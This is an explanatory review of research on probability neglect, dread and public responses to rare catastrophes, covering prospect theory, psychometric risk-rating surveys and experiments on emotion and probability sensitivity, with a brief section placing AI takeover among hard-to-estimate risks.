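# Probability neglect and dread in public responses to low-probability catastrophes

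## Expected loss, dread and the ways people disregard probability

Psychologists and economists have long studied how the public responds to disasters that are unlikely in any given year, such as floods, earthquakes, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks. They have found that many households on flood plains go without flood insurance, yet the same public demands action against remote hazards that frighten it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, expect any terrorist attack to bring calls for a substantial government response, even where the danger is far smaller than that from hazards people dread less. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) ask both what leads people to protect themselves against rare, severe losses and what makes the risks of a technology acceptable.

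People often go without flood insurance but react strongly to terrorism, so they can't simply be exaggerating all small risks or ignoring them all. Part of the explanation may be dread, which survey researchers use to mean a group of judgments that tend to go together, namely that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and frightening. Another part may be probability neglect, which means responding to how bad an outcome is while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in a 2002 article.

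### Expected loss and expected utility

Judging whether people insure too little or worry too much requires a standard. The simplest is expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A house with a 1-in-25 chance each year of $50,000 in flood damage has an expected loss of $2,000 a year. An insurer covering thousands of such houses, spread out so that they don't all flood together, would pay out about that much per house each year.

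A household has only one house, and losing $50,000 at once may hurt more than 25 times as much as losing $2,000. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each sum of money with its utility, a number for how much the outcome matters to the person, then multiplying each utility by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a household owns $200,000 and its utility rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a common textbook assumption. Its willingness to pay for full flood cover, the most it would give to remove the risk, is about $2,290 a year. This is somewhat more than the expected loss, so insurance can leave both the household and the insurer better off.

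If the chance of a flood halves to 1 in 50, the household's willingness to pay also falls by almost exactly half, to about $1,150. Under the theory, willingness to pay is generally almost proportional to probability when probabilities are small, and experimenters usually judge people's answers against this benchmark.

People often don't choose as the benchmark prescribes. In *Decision processes for low probability events*, Camerer and Kunreuther (1989) surveyed the evidence and concluded that expected utility does not adequately describe how individuals choose. Part of the difficulty is that real homeowners seldom have a figure like 1 in 25 to work with. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), which came out of a workshop, uses the example of a riverside homeowner considering flood insurance and examines how well people choose when the probability of a large loss is both low and ambiguous.

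### How prospect theory weights a probability

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the best-known attempt to describe what people do instead. In this theory people value gains and losses from where they stand, and they multiply each value by a decision weight in place of the probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight on a loss:

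w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the probability, w(p) is its weight, and g sets how sensitive the weight is to the probability. The weight equals the probability when g is 1, but when g is below 1 the curve is steep near zero and near certainty, and flatter in between. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g from the choices of 25 graduate students and got a median of 0.69 for losses.

For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01 raised to the power 0.69 is 0.0417, and 0.99 raised to the same power is 0.9931. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.04, so the 1% chance is overweighted and counts in the decision as if it were 4%. For a 99% chance, the denominator is the same and the numerator is 0.9931, so the chance is underweighted at about 0.945. This is only about 24 times the weight of the 1% chance, although the loss is 99 times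 as likely. Overweighting changes to underweighting at a probability of about 0.38.

A person's decision weight for an outcome can differ from the probability they believe it has. Someone can know that the chance is 1% and still choose as if it were 4%.

For the house by the river, the formula turns the 4% yearly chance of a flood into a weight of almost 0.10. The theory also includes a value function, in which a doubled loss feels a little less than twice as bad. With both parts combined, the theory predicts that the owner should be willing to pay about $3,500 a year to be rid of an expected loss of $2,000. Botzen and van den Bergh reached the same conclusion about climate risks in general. In their work, cited in the review *Kahneman’s Insights for Climate Risks*, overweighting and loss aversion together raise the demand for protection above what expected utility predicts. The standard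 form of prospect theory therefore makes it harder to explain why people on flood plains go uninsured.

However, Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula only between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and the chances of 1%, 4% and 99% whose weights are calculated above all fall outside that range. Their raw data are irregular at low probabilities. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, so doubling the possible loss nearly quintupled the equivalent sure loss. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, and that the curve is not well-behaved there. Most catastrophes that worry the public have yearly probabilities well under 1%.

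Later work has strengthened the evidence for the middle of the curve much more than for its ends. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found a mean sensitivity of 0.68, where 1 would be full sensitivity to probability. The papers used several formulas, so this measure is related to g but not identical to it. The studies varied widely, and the way experimenters asked their questions predicted the estimates better than any other feature. Still, the finding that people respond too weakly to probability in the ordinary range is among the most solid in this field. Experimenters rarely include extreme probabilities, so estimates of how people weight a chance of one in 100,000 are mostly extrapolation.

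The cause of the weak response is disputed. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, had people value riskless payments presented like lotteries, such as 10% of $25 for certain, and found much the same distortions as with real lotteries. This would suggest that the distortions come from difficulty with the arithmetic and have little to do with attitudes to risk. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blamed a confusing design, because three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions and they drove the result. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the distortions persist among the remaining quarter when measured by the mean instead of the median. Whoever is right, none of these participants faced anything to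 be afraid of, so a weak response to probability does not require fear.

### Three reactions to a small probability

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three reactions that have quite different consequences. Suppose again that a flood would do $50,000 of damage. The expected yearly loss is $50 if the chance of a flood each year is 1 in 1,000, and $5 if it is 1 in 10,000.

One homeowner would pay $60 a year for protection against the larger risk and $50 for protection against the smaller. This is probability insensitivity, in which the response changes with the probability but by much less than it should. A person can fail to feel any difference between two chances that both seem "small", with or without strong emotion.

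Another person would pay $20,000 to protect against either risk, treating a small probability of flooding almost as if it were certain. This is the most extreme form of probability neglect.

A third would pay nothing in either case. This homeowner has a threshold of concern, a probability below which a risk counts as zero.

In all three reactions, the amount people pay barely changes with the probability. To tell the reactions apart, a researcher has to look at how much people pay, not just at how payments differ between two probabilities. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe neglect as valuing the removal of two risks almost equally when one is 20 or more times as likely. That pattern could come from paying far too much to avoid the unlikely harm, paying too little to avoid the likely one, or both. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, also counts sorting situations into "safe" and "unsafe"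 as a form of neglect, which puts the person who panics and the person who never thinks about floods under one label. It is clearer to keep "probability neglect" for the panic and "threshold of concern" for the indifference.

People can either overweight or dismiss the same hazard. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* reports that people in a Swiss study generally overweighted the probability of flooding, while people in a Dutch study, where the probability was very low, underweighted it, consistent with a threshold below which people disregard a risk. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, also note that individuals either overestimate how often such events happen or dismiss them entirely. The same person may well do both at different times. If so, the two habits are compatible, because the flood falls below the threshold while the frightening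 hazard falls above it and gets more weight than its probability warrants. On this account, probability alone does not lift a hazard over the threshold, which leaves open what else is involved.

### The availability heuristic

Memory may help explain why people misjudge probabilities. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched a neighbour's house flood tends to give a higher estimate of the chance of a flood than someone who has not, even when both face the same risk.

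Sunstein points out that the availability heuristic is a different process from probability neglect. People who use the heuristic still judge how likely an event is, by how easily examples come to mind, while people who neglect probability don't consider the likelihood at all. In principle, a researcher could separate the two by asking for an estimate. If a vivid image makes people raise their estimate and pay more to avoid the risk, they are using the availability heuristic. If their estimate stays low and they still pay a great deal, they are neglecting probability. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to know which process is driving behaviour, and a vivid image can easily trigger both.

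The difference between availability and probability neglect matters most for catastrophes that have never happened. Nobody can recall an example of one, so availability alone should keep probability estimates low, unless films and news stories stand in for memories. People can still neglect the probability of such a catastrophe as long as they can picture and fear the outcome.

### AI takeover and capability jumps

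Two scenarios from debates about artificial intelligence raise this problem. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. In a capability jump, AI abilities rise very far in a short time, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. Some people fear that a jump could lead to a takeover, though a jump is not harmful in itself.

It is uncertain whether AI takeover is a low-probability catastrophe. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and their estimates of the related risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. Past frequency cannot settle the question, and McMillan and colleagues call it an unreliable guide even for rare events that have happened before. Someone who thinks takeover is fairly likely and is alarmed by it is not neglecting probability. Sunstein allows that people who cannot assign a probability might do well to focus on the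 worst case, so those who have no idea how likely takeover is may not be neglecting probability either.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have studied these reactions with several methods, and some of the disagreement between their results comes from the methods. In rating surveys, people score many hazards on scales such as how dreaded or how controllable they are. The scores show which judgments are correlated across hazards, including hazards that have never struck, but not what anyone would give up to be safer.

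Experiments that state probabilities to participants come closest to isolating the effect of probability, because the experimenter can change that number and nothing else. But these experiments are artificial, because the stakes are small or imaginary and participants are given a probability that people rarely have in real life.

When people make the same choice repeatedly, the result can reverse. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants chose over many trials and picked the risky option 79% of the time when it carried a rare but large loss, as if the loss did not exist. A family that has lived beside a river for twenty years without a flood is arguably closer to those participants than to a student reading "1%" off a screen. This may partly explain why people on flood plains respond to risk differently from people in laboratory studies that state the probability.

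*COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* looked for neglect directly by recording which information people opened before deciding on a vaccine. It counted neglect whenever someone looked at an outcome but not at its probability. For side effects, this happened in 15% of decisions among opponents of vaccination and 9% among supporters, but the difference was not robust. This measure probably misses some of the neglect that matters, because a person can look at a probability and still give it no weight.

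Insurance records show what people do with their own money. The main measure is take-up, the share of people exposed to a risk who are insured against it. Low take-up is ambiguous. A household may lack flood insurance because the risk falls below its threshold of concern, because it finds the premium too high, because it expects government aid after a flood, or because it does not know that its ordinary policy excludes floods. Studies of real disasters and public warnings capture real behaviour and fear, but the causes are also hard to separate because news coverage, official advice and the danger itself all change in the same week.

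Researchers have no insurance records or past takeovers to study for AI catastrophe, so they rely mainly on ratings, opinion polls and experiments with messages. A poll can measure how many people say they are worried when asked. It is a poorer measure of salience, which is how much attention people give the issue, compared with other issues, when nobody has asked about it. Message experiments can show that a particular wording changes people's answers, usually within minutes of reading it, but researchers must question the same people again later to find out whether the change lasted.

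## Rating surveys of what makes a hazard feel risky

The idea that dread sets some hazards apart comes from questionnaires. Since the late 1970s, psychologists working in what they call the psychometric paradigm have asked people to rate many hazards on the same scales. They then look for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings and test whether a hazard's position on those dimensions predicts how risky people think it is.

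### From death rates to questionnaires

The programme grew out of doubts about a method that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Starr argued that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the accidental deaths it causes. If so, economic and accident statistics can show how much risk the public accepts. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that the acceptable risk of an activity grows roughly with the cube of its benefits, and that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

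This only works if people are content with the risks they now run. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, in Oregon whether they were content with the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 and kept as close to the original questions as they could, so their paper, *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), gives a good picture of the task.

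People judging risk first put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. A separate group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Last came nine scales, each running from 1 to 7:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
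- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent death or serious injury
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or have a gut-level dread of it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

None of the nine characteristics covers how likely a mishap is. The last concerns the chance of death once something has gone wrong. Only the overall risk score reflects likelihood, because respondents had to consider the risk of dying from the activity when they gave it.

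The researchers then averaged all the respondents' ratings of each hazard on each scale. This reduced roughly 20,000 answers to a table of 270 averages, nine for each hazard. Most of the paradigm's best-known results are based on tables of this kind.

In half of their judgments, the League members wanted the hazard made safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance. A 1979 follow-up, *Rating the Risks*, brought in students, members of a business and professional club, and experts. The experts' risk scores followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with deaths, whereas the lay groups' scores followed deaths only moderately. In a larger survey, 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 scales. Slovic's *Perception of risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, presented the approach as a way to understand and anticipate public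 responses to hazards.

### How factor analysis finds a dimension

Many of the nine scales overlap. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with fewer dimensions, and the invented ratings below show how. Each rating is the average of all respondents' answers.

| Hazard | Frightening | Kills many at once | New | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dam | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
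| Hair dye | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The analyst starts by correlating every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. "Frightening" and "kills many at once" correlate at 0.92, and "new" and "poorly understood" at 0.60. The other four correlations are within 0.09 of zero. So the four columns hold roughly two pieces of information.

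Next the analyst rescales each column to have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of this total as possible. Here the best sum gives equal weight to "frightening" and "kills many at once" and no weight to the other two columns. It accounts for 1.92 of the total, or 48%. The computer then looks for the next best weighted sum that doesn't correlate with the first. This one gives equal weight to "new" and "poorly understood" and accounts for a further 40%. This version of the method is called principal components analysis, and it is the usual one in these surveys.

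A scale's loading is its correlation with a dimension. "Frightening" and "kills many at once" each load 0.98 on the dimension that accounts for 48% of the variance, and the other two scales each load 0.89 on the dimension that accounts for 40%. Because the weights are equal, a hazard's position on each dimension is the average of its ratings on that dimension's two scales. On the first and second dimensions respectively, the chemical plant is at 6.5 and 6, the dam at 6.5 and 2, the hair dye at 1.5 and 6, and the bicycle at 1.5 and 2, so the four hazards sit at the corners of a map.

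Researchers name each dimension themselves, based on which scales load on it. Someone who labelled one side of this map "dread" would be describing two columns, only one of which is about fear. The method can only detect qualities that researchers included in the table. If people disliked the hair dye because its maker had lied to them, no column would show it. Researchers collect ratings of perceived risk separately from the table and then test how well positions on the map predict them.

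### Dread and unknown risk

Two dimensions recurred across the surveys, dread and unknown risk. Dread combines judgments about control, choice, deadliness and fear. Unknown risk covers judgments that a hazard is new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed to it. Some surveys also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

The map that Slovic and colleagues used puts nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology high on both dimensions. Nerve gas, dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but familiar. Microwave ovens, contraceptives and water chlorination are unfamiliar without being dreaded, and cars, bicycles and power mowers are low on both. These placements date from around 1980, and some have since moved. The averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013 look like this for six of the hazards,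 with perceived risk on the open-ended scale that starts at 10:

| Hazard | Dreaded | Kills many at once | Fatal | Controllable | Unknown to those exposed | Old | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 77 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 50 |
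| Food colouring | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 20 |

Dread predicted what laypeople wanted much better than the other dimension did. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The experts' judgments were only weakly related to either dimension.

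In *Rating the Risks*, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Students and League members ranked it the riskiest item on the list, though the business club put it eighth. When respondents imagined a disastrous year for nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in any year. Respondents took it for granted that a disaster would happen and thought about how bad it would be, which seems to explain much of the gap between how risky they found nuclear power and how few people they thought it killed in a normal year.

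But people don't always judge the more dreaded hazard to be the riskier one. The 2013 respondents gave flying much worse scores than driving for dread, catastrophe and lack of control, yet they judged motor vehicles the greater risk, 50 against 34. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, can help explain this. They went back to the survey of 90 hazards, dropped six items such as terrorism and warfare, and used regression to predict average ratings of perceived risk and dread from a hazard's other features. Their dread rating was the single dread scale, not the whole dimension. Perceived risk clearly rose with the number of deaths that respondents expected in an average year. A hazard one standard deviation higher in expected deaths was 0.37 standard deviations higher in perceived risk, other things equal. For dread the figure was 0.05, which is indistinguishable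 from zero. Dread depended instead on threats to future generations, how quickly death comes, and whether many people would die together.

So believing that a hazard killed more people did not make people dread it more. This is only weak evidence of probability neglect, because expected deaths depend on how many people use something as well as how dangerous it is to each of them, and the survey held neither constant.

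Benefits also affected the ratings. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that products and activities that give people pleasure got lower scores for both dread and perceived risk, even though respondents could record the benefits under other questions. A low risk score can therefore partly reflect people's liking for something.

### Surveys with new people, new scales and longer lists

Thirty-five years after the original survey, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 75 Americans through an online labour market and gave them the same 30 items. The risk ranking had changed little, correlating at 0.83 with the original. Two dimensions again summarized the nine scales, accounting for 84% of the variance in the average ratings. The share explained by dread had grown from 21% to 37%, and that dimension now included lack of control and lack of choice. Nuclear power had dropped from the extreme of the unknown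 dimension to tenth out of 30, but participants still dreaded it most. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for more than rough comparisons.

Two of the 1978 results did not replicate in 2013. In 1978, the riskier a hazard seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average they said the present level of risk from handguns was about right. The finding that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities also did not replicate.

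The change may be real, since many of these hazards have become safer. It may also be noise, since some of the 2013 answers are strange. For example, one of the two groups thought on average that skiing, with a perceived risk of only 29, would have to be 12 times safer to be acceptable. Still, it is not settled that people want governments to act on the hazards that feel risky.

Later evidence gives little support to the usual account of the unknown dimension, in which unfamiliarity adds to perceived risk. In the 2013 data, unfamiliarity lowered perceived risk, and the items that respondents thought least understood, such as food colouring, were among those they considered safest. Gregory and Mendelsohn had already found that newness made no difference to dread or perceived risk once the regression included other features.

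Another team of psychologists surveyed 418 people in a household sample and 88 students about 24 societal risks, using 23 scales that included questions about dispute and morality. A hazard is disputed if scientists seem to disagree about the evidence and the public debate is heated. The morality questions were about how reprehensible the matter is, which the original nine scales did not measure. Morality and dread both helped predict how risky people found a hazard overall, but dispute and unknown risk were weak predictors. In the factor analysis, dispute formed its own dimension, while morality merged with dread, which suggests that the risks people find frightening tend also to be the ones they find wrong.

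Another doubt about lists of 30 or even 90 hazards is that the researchers picked the items themselves, and a different choice might have produced a different map. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, addressed this with a collection of ratings called the Basel Risk Norms. They started with 10,351 English nouns and verbs, then used human votes and computed similarity to known hazards to select 1,004 that could count as a risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. 1,506 people each rated 100 of these on a scale from safe to risky, and another 2,360 people each rated 20 of them on the familiar nine scales. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, no one could have adjusted their answers in one set to match their answers in the other.

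Two dimensions again captured almost 80% of the variance in the nine scales, but most of that came from a single dimension centred on dread and deadliness, which correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Whether a risk is new, and whether the people exposed know about it, were tied at least as closely to the first dimension as to the second. Dread therefore reappeared on this much longer list, but unknown risk only partly reappeared as a separate dimension. The length of the list may have contributed, because when a list runs from nearly harmless things to deadly ones, the general contrast between them probably obscures finer distinctions.

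Together, the nine scales explained 82% of the differences in average perceived risk among the 1,004 items when Hussain and colleagues tested the model on items they had not used to fit it. They then added a measure of each word's meaning, built from tens of thousands of people's first associations with words, which raised the share to 91%. Part of what the scales had missed related to how common and familiar each word is, and part to emotion, which is a little surprising because the scales are known for measuring dread.

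### Averages and individuals

A figure like 82% describes ratings averaged over many people, and averaging makes dread look like a better predictor of perceived risk than it is in one person's ratings. Suppose that the true dread and the true riskiness of a set of hazards correlate at 0.9, and that each person's answer adds random error with three times the variance of the real differences between hazards. One person's dread and risk ratings would then correlate at only about 0.23, and dread would explain 5% of the variance in that person's risk ratings. Averaging the answers of 75 people would cancel most of the error, raising the correlation to about 0.87 and the explained share to 75%.

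Averaging people's answers does no harm if they vary only through carelessness, but it hides any real disagreement. Slovic and colleagues cite work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who sorted people by how they rated risks and benefits and found four quite different types, so an average across everyone may not describe any of them. Some people, for instance, saw certain activities as both risky and very beneficial, while others thought that whatever was beneficial must be safe.

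Slovic and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data, using 95 laypeople's ratings of the original 30 hazards. Across hazards, average perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the average desire to see the risk reduced. When they compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.43. Six of the nine scales then had almost no relation to perceived risk. Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or higher for only 13 of the 30 hazards, while the scale for how likely a mishap is to be fatal did so for 22.

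They defended the theory by arguing that a low correlation within one hazard need not count against it. If everybody dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. They pointed to a study by Gardner and colleagues that avoided this problem by recruiting 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group), car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relations found across hazards also appeared between individuals in that study.

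The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg disputed the psychometric model, which he estimated explains about 20% of the variance in raw individual answers. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argued that replications of the results mean little because almost all of them used the same misleading method. He concluded from the evidence that novelty matters little and that dread is a weak predictor that researchers have never measured properly. He also thought people care whether a technology seems unnatural or tampers with nature, which the standard scales didn't measure. Adding questions about this improved his predictions. The later finding about morality similarly suggests that the standard scales were incomplete.

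Other individual-level results are more favorable to the model. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, surveyed 201 people in Norfolk, England, about 13 issues. They also criticize group averages, but found that nine scales of this kind explained up to 50% of the variance in individual risk ratings. They also tested the model's main rival, cultural theory, the idea that people's fears follow from their view of how society should be organized. It never explained more than 14% of the variance.

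Both the 20% and the 82% figures are correct. The scales do very well at explaining average ratings, such as why the public finds nuclear power riskier than bicycles, but much worse at explaining why one neighbour worries about nuclear power and another doesn't. Predicting which catastrophes will alarm the public as a whole mainly requires comparing hazards, so Sjöberg's objection about variance is less damaging for that purpose than it sounds. His objection about how researchers measure dread is more serious.

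### Whether dread is a feeling

Most of the scales in the dread dimension are about consequences and control, although the name suggests an emotion. Even the dread scale is about whether "people" can think calmly about a risk, which a respondent can answer without feeling anything. The original researchers called the dimension "severity" in their 1978 factor analysis, as Fox-Glassman and Weber report it, and "dread" became the usual name only later. In that analysis, the scale most closely tied to the dimension was how likely a mishap is to kill, with a loading of 0.91. The dread scale loaded at 0.60, slightly less than it did on the other dimension.

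In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested experimentally whether the dread dimension measures feeling. He gave 1,838 people from 28 countries a questionnaire based on the dread scales, worded neutrally for some and emotionally for others. If the dimension does measure feeling, the emotional wording should have raised the scores. It did not raise them on the severity scales. The wording mattered mainly for personal control and voluntary choice, which had much less influence on how bad people thought the consequences would be. Griffiths concluded that the dread dimension is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that the emotion in it belongs to a separate factor of control and choice.

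This is probably the most important weakness of the rating surveys for studying probability neglect, which is supposed to happen when a strong feeling makes people ignore the odds. If a high dread score mostly means "this would kill a lot of people and nobody could stop it", it could come from someone who feels no fear. Griffiths's test is limited, however, because a change of wording may be too weak to frighten anyone, in which case unchanged scores are little evidence about people who are afraid.

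Newer questionnaires measure feelings and probability separately. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, describe one by Walpole and Wilson that asks about feelings toward a hazard, the severity of its consequences, the chance of being exposed to it, and the chance of harm once exposed. In Walpole and Wilson's tests, feelings and severity each predicted overall perceived risk for every type of hazard, while the two probability measures predicted it less strongly and less reliably. So when people rate a hazard's risk, they seem to draw more on how bad it would be and how it makes them feel than on how likely they think it is. This fits probability insensitivity, and the finding is based on people's own probability estimates rather than numbers supplied by an experimenter.

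Small differences in these scores are somewhat suspect because the order of the questions can affect the ratings. When Meier and Song shuffled the questions for 1,352 people, ratings of severity and feeling moved towards the probability ratings if the probability questions came first. Severity ratings also moved towards feeling ratings if the feeling questions came first. Asking about severity and feeling first did not shift the probability ratings, but the order of the probability questions themselves mattered. When people first rated the chance of exposure, their ratings of the chance of harm once exposed moved towards that rating. A questionnaire that starts with worry may therefore produce somewhat different severity ratings from one that ends with it.

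### Judgments about a named hazard

The researcher names the hazard in all of these surveys, so someone who has not thought about nuclear power for ten years can still rate it 6 out of 7 for dread. The ratings therefore measure salience no better than polls do.

Respondents also give up nothing when they rate a hazard. They were instructed to call a risk acceptable if more safety was not worth its price, but they were not told the price. The original list contained no natural hazards such as floods, though some later lists included them.

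The scales may also fail to predict how people will react to a hazard that is new to them. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Johnson and Tversky asked people to judge directly how similar 18 hazards were, including natural disasters and diseases. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although it scored very differently from both on the usual scales. Johnson and Tversky suspected that such similarities influence what people fear. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which is just as easy to tamper with. If they were right, the public's reaction to an unfamiliar catastrophe may depend heavily on what it reminds people of.

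Hazards that kill many people at once also tend to be involuntary and hard to control, so it is hard to tell from a survey which of these features makes people uneasy. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, regression gives odd results. In the 2013 data, with the other scales held constant, perceived risk was higher for hazards that respondents thought more controllable, and the dread scale had no significant effect. In the 1980s, Slovic and colleagues suggested making up descriptions of hazards in which catastrophe, control and the other features vary independently, to see which of them changes people's judgments.

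## Experiments on emotion and sensitivity to probability

In a typical experiment on probability neglect, researchers describe a harm, tell different people different odds of it, and ask each person how much they would pay to avoid it. Researchers can test the central claim of Sunstein's 2002 essay, that strong emotion makes people neglect probability, by also varying how upsetting the harm is.

To blame emotion, a researcher has to find more insensitivity than people show when they are calm. Calm people already show a lot.

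### Small probabilities without strong emotion

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, the average premium people would pay for insurance was the same whether the chance was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. It was also much the same at 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Expected loss differs about a hundredfold across each range.

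Each participant saw only one of these probabilities, which probably explains much of the result. Someone who reads that a chemical plant has a 1 in 1 million chance of an accident can tell that the number is small, but not whether it is small for a chemical plant. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this a problem of evaluability, meaning how easily a person can judge a value with nothing to compare it to. Most people know how they feel about a toxic leak, so that feeling, rather than the probability, may determine how much they offer to pay.

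Kunreuther and his colleagues tested whether comparisons with other risks, such as deaths in car accidents, helped laypeople tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, and recommended describing several scenarios at different points on the probability scale so that people can draw on their own feelings about familiar risks. For example, a driver with some sense of how dangerous a car journey is can judge whether the plant is more or less dangerous than that.

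Showing people two probabilities side by side helps less than one might expect, because they can see which is larger but not how much more to pay for the larger risk reduction. Sunstein describes a British survey in which more than 40% of respondents would pay the same for safety improvements of very different sizes. In a later study, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut should be worth about three times as much.

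These results all come from hypothetical questions, and people may judge risks more sensibly when making real purchases. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the probability of serious harm. A minority of well-informed buyers could move prices, even if most customers would do badly on a survey about these risks.

### Electric shocks, kisses and cash

The best-known evidence that emotion makes insensitivity worse comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to name the most they would pay to get out of it. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. The shock was meant as an affect-rich outcome, one that arouses strong feeling, and the penalty as an affect-poor one. The median payments were:

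| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty. Yet they did not regard the shock as the worse outcome, since they would pay less to avoid it than to avoid the penalty when either was nearly certain.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that prospect theory alone gives no reason to expect this, since its decision weights depend on the probability and not on the kind of harm. Rottenstreich and Hsee kept the weights but proposed that they are more distorted for affect-rich outcomes. A simple variant of the weighting formula shows how much more:

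w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)

As before, g sets how sensitive the weight is to the probability. If people pay in proportion to the weight, the ratio between their payments at 99% and at 1% is 99 raised to the power g. The penalty's ratio of 18 requires a g of about 0.63, close to the usual estimates for money. The shock's ratio of 1.4 requires a g of about 0.08, at which a 1% chance of a shock counts as if it were 41%, and a 99% chance as if it were 59%. By the same arithmetic, people would pay $17 to avoid a certain shock and $19 to avoid a certain penalty. The median payments are therefore what one would expect if people disliked the two outcomes about equally but barely distinguished a 1% chance of a shock from a 99% chance.

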